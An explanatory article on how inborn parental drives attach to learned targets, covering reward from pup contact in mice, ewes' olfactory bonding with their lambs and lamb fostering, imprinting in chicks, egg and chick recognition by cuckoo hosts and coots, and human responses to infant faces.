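Learning from reward has to start with something the animal already finds rewarding. Xie and colleagues conclude that this first reward is contact with the pup. But contact combines warmth, touch, smell and taste, and nobody has established which of these activates the dopamine neurons of a female with no experience of pups. Jamieson and Kohl describe how infant cues become attractive as an important open question and note that researchers know especially little about touch.

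Suckling cannot be the only source of reward, because virgins have no milk and still work to reach pups, but it might add to the reward for mothers. Smell and sound alone probably don't make pups rewarding, at least to virgins, because virgin rats initially avoid pups and virgin mice can find pups' distress cries unpleasant.

The reward could also come from retrieving the pup rather than touching it. Day and Shea describe a 1973 experiment by Van Hemel in which virgin mice could press one lever for a pup behind a barrier or another for a pup they could carry to the nest. They consistently preferred the pup they could carry. But the barrier also restricted contact, so the reward may still have come from touching the pup.

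Retrieval may also be rewarding partly because it ends a pup's unpleasant distress cries. These cries activate cells in the lateral habenula, a region that processes unpleasant events and signals to the tail of the ventral tegmental area. In *The Lateral Habenula Is Necessary for Maternal Behavior*, Benedict, Cudmore and colleagues (2025) found that mouse mothers with habenula lesions severely neglected their own pups, and that silencing the region seemed to prevent first-time mothers from learning to retrieve. These results suggest that the habenula does more than discourage mothers. Relief when a pup stops crying might help mothers learn to retrieve, though these experiments did not test that directly.

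Even the reward of touching a pup may be partly learned, since mice that grow up among littermates could come to associate the feel and smell of a small, warm body with heat and milk. To test this, researchers could raise females without littermates and record their dopamine neurons when they first encounter warmth, pup odour or a soft, pup-sized object, each presented alone.

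## How a ewe learns to accept only her own lamb

A female mouse that has learned to fetch pups will fetch any pup, but a ewe becomes attached to a particular lamb. Just after giving birth, she will lick and nurse almost any newborn lamb. Within a few hours, she lets only her own lamb suckle and butts others away. Her drive to nurse is now directed at one lamb, whose smell she first encountered that day. This makes sheep the clearest example among mammals of an inborn drive finding a learned target.

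Researchers distinguish a ewe's maternal responsiveness, her readiness to care for any newborn, from her maternal selectivity, her refusal to nurse any lamb but her own. To test selectivity, they put a strange lamb in the ewe's pen for a few minutes, do the same with her own, and count bleats, head butts and successful attempts to suckle. *Ewe-lamb bond of experienced and inexperienced mothers undernourished during gestation* reports that about two hours after birth, 12 experienced mothers averaged 3.4 aggressive acts towards a strange lamb and fewer than 0.1 towards their own. *Amniotic fluid is important for the maintenance of maternal responsiveness* (Poindron, Otal and colleagues, 2010) reports that at least 80% of ewes are selective by four hours after birth.

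### Stretching of the birth canal

A ewe that is not about to give birth usually ignores or attacks lambs. In the last days of pregnancy her progesterone falls and her oestradiol rises, but these hormones do little by themselves. Kendrick and Keverne (1991), in *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, gave hormones to ewes without ovaries. They also stretched the birth canal for five minutes to imitate the passage of a lamb.

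| Treatment | Ewes that had been mothers before | Ewes that had never given birth |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen for 48 hours | No change | No change |
| Stretching without hormones | No positive response to lambs | No positive response to lambs |
| Oestrogen, then stretching | Licked, sniffed and approached lambs, with less aggression | Less aggression and withdrawal only |
| Two weeks of progesterone, then oestrogen | Less aggression and withdrawal, more sniffing | Less aggression and withdrawal, more sniffing |
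| Progesterone, oestrogen, then stretching | Stronger care than with oestrogen and stretching | Still no licking or other clear care |

Hormones prepare the ewe to care for a lamb, and stretching of the birth canal starts the behaviour. First-time mothers usually care for their lambs after a real birth, so birth must also provide something that an imitation using hormones and stretching lacked.

Stretching of the birth canal works largely by releasing oxytocin in the brain. Epidural anaesthesia during labour numbs the birth canal and reduces this release, and ewes that receive it do not begin to care for their lambs. Injecting oxytocin into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain restores their maternal behaviour. Sosnowski and Brosnan (2024), in *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems*, also describe a 1987 experiment on seven ewes without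 ovaries that had received oestrogen. When given oxytocin in the brain, these ewes licked lambs, let them suckle and attacked them less, much as they did after stretching.

Ewes can bond with lambs without giving birth. *Successful fostering of orphan lambs by non-pregnant ewes induced to lactate* describes six ewes that came into milk after six weeks of hormone treatment. They were indifferent to the orphans at first, and handlers had to restrain them mildly so that the lambs could suck. But all six bonded strongly, one within 80 minutes, four more by 10 hours and the last by 24 hours. Nursing, like birth, raises oxytocin in a ewe's brain, so suckling may have triggered bonding as birth normally does, but more slowly.

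### The smell of a newborn

Amniotic fluid surrounds the foetus and wets the newborn's coat. Ewes find it repellent throughout pregnancy and highly attractive around birth. Keller and Lévy (2012), in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system*, describe a test without lambs in which experimenters offered ewes two troughs of food, one contaminated with the fluid. After zinc sulphate had destroyed the smell-sensing lining of their noses, ewes neither avoided the fluid nor clearly preferred it.

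Wetting a dry, day-old lamb from another ewe with amniotic fluid makes a ewe that has just given birth more likely to accept the lamb. The fluid can come from any sheep but not from another species, so it signals a newborn lamb but carries little information about whose lamb it is. When experimenters wash the fluid off, first-time mothers often refuse to nurse their own lambs and may attack them, while experienced mothers lick their lambs less but still accept them.

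Poindron and colleagues tested whether experienced mothers could do without amniotic fluid. They washed some newborns with water and a soft brush, kept others for four hours in a mesh cage in the mother's pen, where she could see and smell the lamb but not touch it, and did both to a third group. All 10 control mothers accepted their lambs afterwards, as did all 10 whose lambs were only washed and 11 of the 12 whose lambs were only caged. But 7 of the 15 mothers whose lambs were both washed and caged rejected them. Experienced mothers evidently need the fluid too, but a small amount is enough.

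Amniotic fluid also seems to carry some of the lamb's individual smell. Mothers of washed lambs were more accepting of a strange lamb, but only if it had also been washed. If washing had made mothers less attentive to their own lambs, they should have become more tolerant of unwashed strangers too. In an earlier study, about 30% of mothers were already selective when the lamb was born. They had been licking up fluid from the ground since their waters broke, so they may have begun learning the lamb's smell before its birth.

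The attraction to amniotic fluid is the part of this sequence most likely to be inborn. First-time mothers depend on it most, so it cannot come from having raised lambs before. Even if a ewe learned the smell in the womb, that would not explain why it attracts her only around the time she gives birth.

### Learning one lamb

Ewes that cannot smell still care for lambs, but they do not become selective and will nurse strangers as well as their own. This happens whether experimenters remove the sense of smell with zinc sulphate or by cutting the olfactory nerves. Cutting the vomeronasal nerves has little effect on care or selectivity. In virgin male mice, by contrast, the vomeronasal organ drives attacks on pups.

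Keller and Lévy discuss a conflicting experiment by Booth and Katz, in which sealing the entrance to the vomeronasal organ impaired ewes' selectivity but zinc sulphate did not. The zinc sulphate probably had no effect because the dose was too low, at about 2 millilitres per nostril compared with 50 in the experiments where it did impair selectivity. The sealing result is harder to dismiss, but Keller and Lévy doubt that the organ matters here because ewes can bond with a lamb they smell but never touch.

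The smell a ewe learns is complicated. Chemists found 133 volatile compounds in the wool of Döhne Merino lambs, in mixtures that were very similar in twins but differed between families. When they dressed strange lambs in jackets sprayed with synthetic copies of a lamb's mixture, the ewes still rejected them. Adding one strong scent does not make a ewe accept a strange lamb either. She learns to recognise a newborn that experimenters have sprayed with a new odour, but later rejects a stranger sprayed with the same odour.

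An experiment with identical twins tested how far a lamb's genes determine its smell. Each ewe carried twins that were not genetically hers, so she could not have recognised them by their resemblance to herself. Experimenters removed one twin at birth, and the ewe later accepted it more readily than a stranger, which suggests that genes affect smell. But ewes that had spent four hours in free contact with the twin they kept could tell the two apart, so part of the smell must arise after birth, perhaps from the mother's saliva and milk.

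A ewe bonds normally with an unrelated lamb if she adopts it at birth, according to *Interactions with the young down-regulate adult olfactory neurogenesis and enhance the maturation*. The newborn can even be from another species. In Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*, the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick describes having sheep foster 18 newborn goats and goats foster 21 newborn lambs.

Whether a ewe accepts a lamb depends more on timing than on kinship. If a farmer or experimenter removes her lamb at birth, her readiness to mother any lamb fades within hours, and the sensitive period lasts about 12 hours. If a lamb is present, she learns its smell in roughly two to four hours. She then learns to recognise it from a distance by sight and sound. *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare* reports that this happens around 12 hours after birth. Experienced mothers can do this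 after about six hours of contact, while first-time mothers need a whole day. Both rely on smell to decide which lamb may suckle.

### What changes in the olfactory bulb

Signals from the nose go first to the olfactory bulb, at the front of the brain. Its main output neurons, the mitral cells, release glutamate, which excites neighbouring granule cells. The granule cells then release GABA, which inhibits the mitral cells.

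In *Changes in the sensory processing of olfactory signals induced by birth in sheep*, Kendrick, Levy and Keverne (1992) recorded from mitral cells in the olfactory bulbs of awake ewes. During pregnancy, the cells responded to food, but none responded to lambs or amniotic fluid. After birth, many responded to lamb odours, and a small proportion of these responded best to the ewe's own lamb.

Noradrenaline helps create this pattern. Its release in the bulb rises sharply at birth and temporarily frees the mitral cells from inhibition. Nitric oxide, a gas that can carry a message backwards across a synapse, then strengthens the glutamate signal. *Formation of olfactory memories mediated by nitric oxide* (Kendrick, Guevara-Guzman and colleagues, 1997) reports that ewes learn their lamb's smell within two hours of giving birth. When experimenters destroyed the noradrenaline fibres to the bulb,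 or blocked one type of noradrenaline receptor there, fewer ewes formed the memory, but they still cared for their lambs as usual.

This resembles what oxytocin does in the auditory cortex of mice. In both cases a chemical temporarily weakens inhibition, and the animal learns the smell or sound present at the time.

GABA matters more once the ewe has memorised her lamb's odour. That odour then raises both glutamate and GABA in the bulb, while an unfamiliar lamb's does not. Keller and Lévy suggest that the extra GABA silences all mitral cells except those that process the familiar smell. In support of this, a drug that blocks GABA receptors in the bulb stops a ewe from recognising a lamb she has already learned.

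The bulb also gains new neurons throughout adult life, but in sheep they take about four months to mature, so those born around lambing mature far too late to store the memory. Neurons born earlier could still take part. Ewes that have spent two days with a lamb have fewer immature neurons in the bulb than non-pregnant ewes. Keller and Lévy think less competition might help the remaining ones mature, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

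The review *Maternal responsiveness and maternal selectivity in domestic sheep and goats* (2007) concludes that rising oestrogen and the stretching of the birth canal activate responsiveness and selectivity at the same time. The ewe's drive becomes directed at her own lamb because giving birth both makes her want to care for a newborn and starts a period in which she can learn its smell. During this period, the amniotic fluid on the lamb attracts her to sniff it.

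### Care without selectivity

Beyond the olfactory bulb, care and selectivity depend on different parts of the brain. Numbing either the medial or the cortical amygdala after birth impairs a ewe's memory for her lamb's odour. When experimenters kept either area numb for the first eight hours, ewes accepted their own lambs but also let unfamiliar lambs suckle. Numbing the MPOA during labour disrupted almost all maternal behaviour.

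Keller and Lévy propose that the lamb's odour signal travels from the olfactory bulb through the amygdala to the MPOA. If so, the MPOA need not represent the particular lamb, because it could drive care whenever the amygdala passes the signal on. Experimenters have tested the stages of this route separately, but not the whole route.

Ewes that can't smell, or whose amygdala has been numbed, accept every lamb rather than rejecting them all. Acceptance therefore seems to be the default after birth, and a ewe uses her own lamb's smell mainly to learn which lambs to reject.

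### How farmers use this to foster orphans

Farmers often have a ewe whose lamb has died and another lamb that needs a mother, either an orphan or a third lamb that its own mother cannot feed. The methods for getting the ewe to adopt the lamb mostly recreate the signals of birth. In *A Biological Trick for Fostering Lambs and Kids*, Pettifor recommends reaching into the birth canal with a gloved hand and stretching the cervix for three to eight minutes. The ewe may push as if in labour. Meanwhile, an assistant covers the orphan in birth fluids and puts it in front of her.

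An orphan must be introduced within a day or so of the ewe giving birth, and the sooner the better. For an older orphan, Pettifor advises tying three of its legs together so that it struggles to stand, as a newborn does, because an experienced mother may reject a lamb that is too steady on its feet. The ewe therefore uses more cues than smell. In a farm trial at Moulton College in England, birth fluids worked better than restraining the ewe or stretching her cervix, according to Farmers Weekly's *Ewe fostering proves best for lambs*.

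Once a ewe has bonded with her lamb, it is harder to get her to accept another, but transferring her own lamb's smell to it can help. In an experiment reported in *Fostering lambs by odor transfer*, the lambs of 47 ewes wore cloth jackets for two or three days, and then researchers replaced each ewe's young with two unfamiliar lambs. When these lambs wore jackets that smelled of the ewe's own young, 90% of ewes with twins accepted both, but only 14% of ewes with a single lamb did. Perhaps a ewe that has bonded with one lamb notices that there are now two.

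All these methods work because a ewe has no direct way to check whether a lamb is hers. She relies on finding a wet newborn in front of her just after her birth canal has stretched. In natural conditions this is usually reliable, because ewes leave the flock to give birth and the nearest newborn is nearly always their own. It can also fail without human involvement. Pettifor mentions newborns "stolen" by other mothers, and lambs that wander off while their mother is busy with a twin. The birth mothers may then reject these lambs, and the same stretching technique can reunite them.

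### Why mice and rats accept any pup

A rat mother usually keeps a solitary nest, so another female's pups are unlikely to turn up in it. Sosnowski and Brosnan argue that she therefore gains little by telling her own pups from strangers. Sheep live in flocks and have only one or two lambs, which can stand and follow within hours of birth. A ewe that nursed every lamb that approached her would soon be feeding other ewes' lambs, leaving less milk for her own.

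Other farm animals fit this explanation reasonably well. Rabbit pups are helpless and stay in the burrow, where their mother visits them for a few minutes a day. She does not learn to recognise them. Piglets are more mobile and leave the nest within about ten days. They sometimes steal milk from other sows, which tolerate this fairly well, perhaps because a sow with a large litter loses less by feeding one extra piglet.

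Litter size cannot fully explain why ewes accept only their own lambs. D'man and Romanov sheep often have several lambs at once, yet *Mother-young bonding in prolific D'man and Romanov sheep* reports that 21 of 27 ewes of these breeds rejected an unfamiliar lamb a day after giving birth. Their lambs still run about in a flock, which may matter more than how many lambs each ewe has.

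## Birds that learn whom to follow and whom to feed

After giving birth, a ewe learns to recognize whichever newborn she finds in front of her as her lamb. Chicks, ducklings and goslings instead learn to recognize their parent. They can walk soon after hatching, and being alone is dangerous, so they need to learn quickly whom to follow. Biologists call this kind of learning filial imprinting. Douglas Spalding first described it, according to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, but the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous. Geese that Lorenz hatched in an incubator became attached to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) notes that for some of them, this was Lorenz's boots.

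A gosling must learn what its parent looks like, and learning the details takes hours. Young birds also favour some objects before they have learned anything, so imprinting is more than attachment to the first thing that moves.

### What a chick learns from a red box

Most laboratory work on imprinting uses domestic chicks. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A chick raised in the dark watches either a red box or a blue cylinder, lit from inside and rotating. Later it can approach either one. The preference score is the percentage of its approach directed towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only that object. The two objects work about equally well, so a high score reflects learning rather than an inborn preference for one of them.

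Fifteen minutes of training gives a chick a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour of training produces about the same preference score, but it makes the preference harder to weaken by showing the chick the other object the next day.

Chicks take longer to learn to tell two similar individuals apart. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed jungle fowl (the wild ancestor of the chicken), chicks preferred it to another stuffed fowl with similar plumage. Early in training, chicks also go through a phase of preferring things that differ slightly from the familiar object. This preference would lead a chick to look at its mother from new angles and so learn more about her.

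Chicks seem to combine these views into one individual. In one experiment, they saw two views of a model hen in alternation and then had to tell the views apart to get a warm reward. Chicks that had seen the views in rapid alternation were slower to learn this, as if they treated both as the same hen. Ducklings can learn something more abstract, the relation between two objects. After imprinting on two objects of the same shape, they preferred a new pair of matching shapes to a new pair that did not match, so they must have learned the relation as well as the shapes themselves.

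### Where the memory is stored

Imprinting depends on a small part of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). When researchers removed it from both sides of the brain before training, chicks did not imprint. They also could not learn to recognise an individual stuffed fowl, though the researchers found no other effects on behaviour. In intact chicks trained on a box or a cylinder, more IMM sites responded to the training object the next day than in untrained chicks, but the number responding to the other object was not higher.

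These results show that the IMM is necessary and that its activity changes with learning. To test whether activity there could also create a preference, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second. When the chicks later saw lights flashing at the two rates, they approached the one that matched their stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain instead had no such effect. The chicks had never followed a flashing light, so the drive to approach is evidently directed at whatever pattern the IMM has stored, even one that experimenters put there.

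The memory takes about a day to stabilize. In one study, chicks that could sleep from hour 5 to hour 11 after training began averaged a preference score of 85. Chicks that researchers kept disturbing during those hours and allowed to rest only afterwards averaged 56, which is not clearly different from no preference. During the first day, a second memory store also develops elsewhere in the brain, in an unknown location, if the right IMM is intact.

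### What chicks prefer before they learn

Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and their colleagues found that whom a chick follows depends on an inborn preference as well as on imprinting. Newly hatched chicks prefer a stuffed jungle fowl to other objects even if they have never seen a bird. The preference appears only after some mild stimulation, which need not be visual. Taking a chick out of a dark incubator and putting it in a running wheel is enough.

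The chicks are attracted mainly to the head and neck, especially the face. The detector is not very selective, since a stuffed duck also attracts them, as does a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. McCabe points out that a preference for one specific individual could be harmful if the parent were absent, and that development without visual input may be unable to produce a much more specific preference.

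A chick's preference for fowl and its memory for a particular object depend on different mechanisms. A toxin that damages the noradrenaline system impairs imprinting but leaves the preference for fowl intact. Ewes also use noradrenaline to learn their lamb's smell, but they don't need noradrenaline to care for the lamb. In chicks, the preference and the memory also seem to involve different brain areas. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* found that part of the amygdala responds to a lifelike social stimulus in chicks with no visual experience. Other work links the preference for certain kinds of motion to the lateral septum.

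Giorgio Vallortigara's group in Italy has since tested which features attract inexperienced chicks. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato showed chicks animations made of a few points of light placed on the body and limbs of a moving animal. The chicks had hatched and lived in darkness, so the animations were the first thing they saw. They preferred points that moved like an animal, whether it was a hen or a cat.

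Later studies added other features:

- **Self-propelled motion.** Chicks are attracted to simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed, according to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*.
- **Faces.** Two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled images with the same colours.
- **Colour.** Chicks prefer red, which is common on the heads of adult chickens.
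- **Facing pairs.** Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, found that female chicks prefer two point-light hens facing each other to two standing back to back. Males showed no preference.

Chicks provide better evidence for inborn detectors than most studies of mice, which usually grow up among littermates. They also provide better evidence than human babies, who have normally been looking at faces for several hours before anyone tests them. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) tested chicks alongside newborn babies for this reason in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*.

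### A crude detector and a precise memory

These results suggest a two-part model, which researchers have also applied to newborn babies' interest in faces. An inborn detector makes the chick approach anything with a few features of a living animal. A separate learning system then stores the details of whatever the chick is near. The detector only has to bring the chick close to its mother for long enough for the chick to learn what she looks like.

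This avoids much of the wiring problem. The genes do not have to specify in advance which cells will represent the hen, because the detector can influence those cells indirectly, by affecting where the chick goes and what it looks at. The detector also affects how strong the attachment becomes. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks develop a stronger preference for an object they were already inclined to approach.

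The model does not fully explain why a chick wants to be near the thing it has learned. Activity in the IMM must somehow reach circuits that produce approach, and the flashing-light experiment suggests that this connection exists before the chick learns what to follow. The areas that respond to social stimuli in inexperienced chicks might help make the learned object appealing, but this is still a guess.

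A chick can therefore go wrong in two ways. Its detector can lead it to the wrong animal, such as a polecat, or it can learn an object that only weakly triggers the detector, such as a red box. Neither error is likely in a nest, where the nearest large moving animal in the first days is nearly always the mother.

### How birds learn their own eggs

Parent birds face the opposite problem of knowing whom to feed, and the common cuckoo exploits it in some species. The cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird. After hatching, the young cuckoo pushes all the other eggs and chicks out of the nest, and the hosts raise only the cuckoo. Because the hosts lose their whole brood, we would expect strong selection for recognising cuckoos.

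Many hosts throw out cuckoo eggs, but rarely all of them. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, studied reed warblers near Nagano in Japan, where cuckoos laid in about a fifth of nests. The warblers rejected 39 of 65 cuckoo eggs, including 14 that the researchers had swapped for one of the warblers' own. Early nesters rejected 87% of cuckoo eggs, mid-season nesters only 30%, and the few late nesters all of them. This pattern suggested a role for age, because young birds tend to start breeding later than older ones, while the latest nests usually belong to birds breeding for the second time that season.

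To check this, the researchers caught females and looked for worn tail feathers left over from their first year. Of 19 females with such feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo egg, compared with 9 of 30 without them.

Lotem and colleagues proposed that a female learns what her eggs look like during her first breeding attempt. Until then she tolerates a range of eggs, and afterwards she rejects any that fall outside the range she has seen. If she learned from the first egg alone, she might reject some of her own later eggs, because their appearance varies. But the longer she keeps learning, the more likely it is that a cuckoo's egg will be among those she learns from.

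Age could affect rejection for other reasons, so changing what a bird has seen is a better test. In two later experiments, which Lotem summarises in *Publications with abstracts*, the same team found that a bird's earlier exposure to its own eggs affected whether it rejected foreign ones. They also found that 94% of the warblers could reject eggs that looked very different from their own. Most birds that accept a cuckoo egg therefore seem able to reject foreign eggs but fail to distinguish the cuckoo's egg from their own.

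Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, studied great reed warblers in Hungary, close relatives of the Japanese birds. They put a foreign egg in each of 34 finished but still empty nests. Once the female had laid five eggs of her own, they removed the foreign egg if it was still there, then swapped one of hers for another foreign egg of the same type. The birds threw out 9 of the 34 early eggs and 18 of the late ones.

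The researchers knew the ages of 19 of these females. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted the foreign egg both times. Among the 11 older birds, four accepted the early egg but rejected the late one, and none did the opposite. The older birds appear to have remembered their eggs from previous years and updated that memory as they laid. But Moskát and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test learning directly. Older birds will also have seen more cuckoos, for example, and seeing cuckoos can make hosts more suspicious.

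In another experiment on the same population, researchers painted extra spots on the warblers' eggs soon after laying, so that the birds saw mostly spotted eggs in their nests. The birds still rejected such eggs as often as other warblers did. This counts against the idea that a warbler learns what its eggs look like afresh each time it breeds, from whatever is in the nest. It does not rule out learning in the first breeding attempt, because most of these birds may have bred before.

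Hosts of brood parasites may do well enough by learning to recognize eggs mainly from their early nests. *Imprinting as an evolutionary strategy for learning egg recognition in brood parasitism*, a mathematical study, found that continuing to learn after the first few nests brings a host little further benefit.

### Why it can pay to accept every chick

Birds that detect small differences between eggs will often feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size. In 1993, Lotem proposed that they accept the chick because learning to recognise their young would be riskier than learning to recognise their eggs. A first-time parent with a parasitised nest would learn to accept both kinds of egg, since the cuckoo's egg lies beside its own. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so the parent would learn that its young look like cuckoos and would reject its own chicks in every later brood.

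A simplified version of the argument shows how harmful this mistake can be. Suppose that cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests, about the rate in Nagano, and count a full brood as 1. A pair that accepts every egg and chick raises a full brood in 80% of nests and nothing in the rest, so it averages 0.8 broods per season.

Now suppose a parent learns to recognise chicks from its first brood. There are two possibilities:

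1. **The first brood is its own (80% of parents).** From then on it raises a full brood in the 80% of nests without a cuckoo. In the other 20%, it rejects the cuckoo chick, but its own young are already dead. The benefit is the time saved, which may allow it to nest again. If that is worth half a brood, the parent averages 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.
2. **The first brood is a cuckoo (20% of parents).** The parent rejects its own chicks for the rest of its life and averages 0.

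Across all parents, learning chicks yields 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 per later season, which is worse than accepting every chick.

Learning to recognize eggs is different, because a parent whose first clutch included a cuckoo egg goes on accepting cuckoo eggs and so does no worse than a parent that never learned. A parent that learned correctly can throw out the cuckoo egg before it hatches and save most of its clutch, which we can count as 0.8 of a brood.

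| Rule | Later average if the first nest had no cuckoo | Later average if it had one | Average over all parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Learn own chicks | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Learn own eggs | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The values for rejecting a cuckoo are invented, but the result for chicks does not depend much on them. Let *p* be the share of nests with a cuckoo and *b* the value of rejecting a cuckoo chick. Accepting everything yields 1 − *p*, and learning to recognize chicks yields (1 − *p*)(1 − *p* + *pb*). Learning does better only if *b* is greater than 1, so rejecting a cuckoo chick would have to be worth more than a full brood. More cuckoos do not change this, because they make correct recognition more useful but also make the parent more likely to learn from a cuckoo.

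The calculation for eggs is more sensitive to its assumptions. It leaves out the risk that a bird throws out one of its own eggs by mistake. Where cuckoos are rare and their eggs closely match the host's, the harm from such mistakes could outweigh the benefit of rejecting eggs.

Lotem's model predicts that parents are more likely to recognise their own chicks when the parasite grows up alongside them, because even a first brood then includes some of the parents' own young to learn from. But Lawes and Marthews (2003), in *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts*, point out that hosts of such parasites don't generally reject the parasite chicks either, so there must be other reasons why hosts accept them.

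Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, challenges the model's assumptions that hosts have to learn to recognise their young and that first-time breeders cannot reject a parasite. In many species, first-time breeders do reject foreign eggs. Grim prefers the simpler explanation that hosts good at removing cuckoo eggs seldom meet a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognising one. The two explanations are compatible. Lotem's model is convincing about what would happen to a bird that learned to recognise its young from its first brood and never revised what it learned, but it does not establish that this is why most hosts accept cuckoos.

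### Coots that learn from the first chicks to hatch

The mistake in Lotem's model can happen in real birds. American coots often lay eggs in each other's nests. Shizuka and Lyon (2010) found in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific* that parents learn to recognise their chicks from the first to hatch, then attack or neglect later chicks that do not match.

To test this, the researchers had some parents meet their own chicks first and others meet chicks from another family first. Both groups then received pairs of chicks, one their own and one a sibling of the foreign chicks. Parents that had started with their own young favoured their own, while those that had started with foreign chicks favoured the siblings of those chicks and drove off their own.

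Coots learn to recognize their own chicks from the first ones to hatch, and in natural nests this rule usually works. Science News reports that coots lay about nine eggs, which hatch over three to ten days, and that the first three chicks are typically the parents' own. Eggs from other coots tend to hatch later. Cuckoo and cowbird chicks usually hatch before the host's young, so a host that followed the coots' rule would learn to recognize the wrong chick.

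Coots learn to recognize their chicks anew each year, according to UCSC, the California university whose researchers did the study. This also limits the damage from a mistake. A coot that learns from an unrelated chick may lose one brood, whereas the parent in Lotem's model loses every later brood as well. Learned recognition is therefore only as reliable as the first examples, but the harm from an error also depends on whether the animal can learn again.

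### Hosts that reject cuckoo chicks

A few hosts do reject cuckoo chicks. In the study *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, superb fairy-wrens, which are small Australian songbirds, abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. They abandoned every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which seldom uses fairy-wrens as hosts, and never abandoned their own broods. They probably reject chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, their regular parasite, less often because those chicks have evolved to resemble young fairy-wrens.

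One cue is the number of chicks. Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues report in *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren* that a single chick in the nest is one trigger for abandonment. A cuckoo that has pushed out its nestmates is always alone, so the parents can detect a likely cuckoo without knowing what either kind of chick looks like. If they relied on this cue alone, they would sometimes abandon their own chick when it was the only survivor.

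Fairy-wrens also use sound to decide whether to feed a brood or abandon it. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* describes how their embryos learn a call in the egg and later include it in their begging, as a "password" that the parents listen for. Because the young learn the call, a parent does not have to learn from its first brood what its own chicks sound like.

Gerygones, another group of small songbirds, go further and throw living cuckoo chicks out of the nest. This saves their own young if the parents act before the cuckoo pushes those chicks out. Fan-tailed gerygones on New Caledonia usually remove the cuckoo within 24 hours of hatching, according to *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*. Begging calls take three or four days to develop a clear structure, so the parents probably rely on sight. Their own chicks have dense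 white down, while cuckoo chicks have sparser down that looks more like bristles.

Nobody knows whether gerygones have to learn this difference. Grim discusses two studies of other gerygone species in which the cuckoos hatched shortly after the hosts' own chicks. The parents could in principle have learned from their own chicks first, as coots do, but Grim thinks they had too little time. Researchers could test for learning by giving first-time parents only a cuckoo chick and seeing which chicks they reject in their next brood.

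## What human parents respond to in infants

Most of the evidence on human parents is correlational. Researchers cannot silence cells in a person's MPOA to see whether care stops, as they have in mice, or randomly assign who gives birth and who adopts. If mothers' brains differ from other women's, parenthood may have changed them, or they may have differed beforehand. Researchers can, however, alter a photograph of a baby, and if people then respond differently, the alteration must be the cause.

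### The features that make a baby cute

In 1943 Konrad Lorenz proposed that a set of simple features makes people find a creature cute and want to look after it. He based this on looking at examples and took no measurements. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, translate his list from the German: a large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes set low, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft elastic skin and chubby cheeks.

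In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues tested the facial features by altering photographs of 17 infants. One version of each infant had a rounder face, a higher forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth. Another had the opposite changes, and a third was unaltered. They kept every change within the range they had measured in 40 real infants.

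Sixty-two students rated how cute the infants were, and another 44 rated how much they wanted to take care of them. Both ratings were highest for the most babyish versions and lowest for the least babyish. Men and women agreed about cuteness, but only women wanted to care for the exaggerated faces more than for the unaltered ones. The same infants appeared in all three versions, so the results are good evidence that the features themselves affect how people respond. They are weaker evidence about actual care, since it takes no effort to say that you would like to look after a baby.

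The same group then used functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from blood oxygen, to scan 16 childless women as they looked at these faces (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009, *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*). The nucleus accumbens, where deleting the oxytocin receptor made mouse mothers abandon their litters, responded more to the most babyish faces than to the other two versions. As the faces became more babyish, its activity also became more closely linked to activity in the fusiform gyrus, which helps to recognise faces. The fusiform gyrus may therefore detect the features and pass the result to the reward system, but this kind of scan can't show which region influences the other.

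Later results are mixed. Kawaguchi and Waller describe two studies by another group that found no effect of these features on brain activity. Those studies tested mothers, whose experience with a baby might explain the difference, though nobody has shown this. *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces* repeated the design with childless women and found that oxytocin lowered their brain response to infant faces, which we would not expect if the hormone simply made babies more rewarding.

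### A very fast response

Kringelbach, Lehtonen and colleagues (2008), in *A Specific and Rapid Neural Signature for Parental Instinct*, studied how quickly the brain distinguishes infants from adults. They used magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and can time them to within milliseconds. Twelve adults pressed a button when a small cross changed colour, while unfamiliar infant and adult faces that they had been told to ignore flashed up. About 130 milliseconds after an infant's face appeared, activity rose in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in judging rewards. Adult faces matched for attractiveness, expression and brightness did not have this effect. The result was the same when the researchers left out the three participants who were parents.

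The response is probably too fast to be deliberate, but it could still be learned. Kringelbach and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of it is innate.

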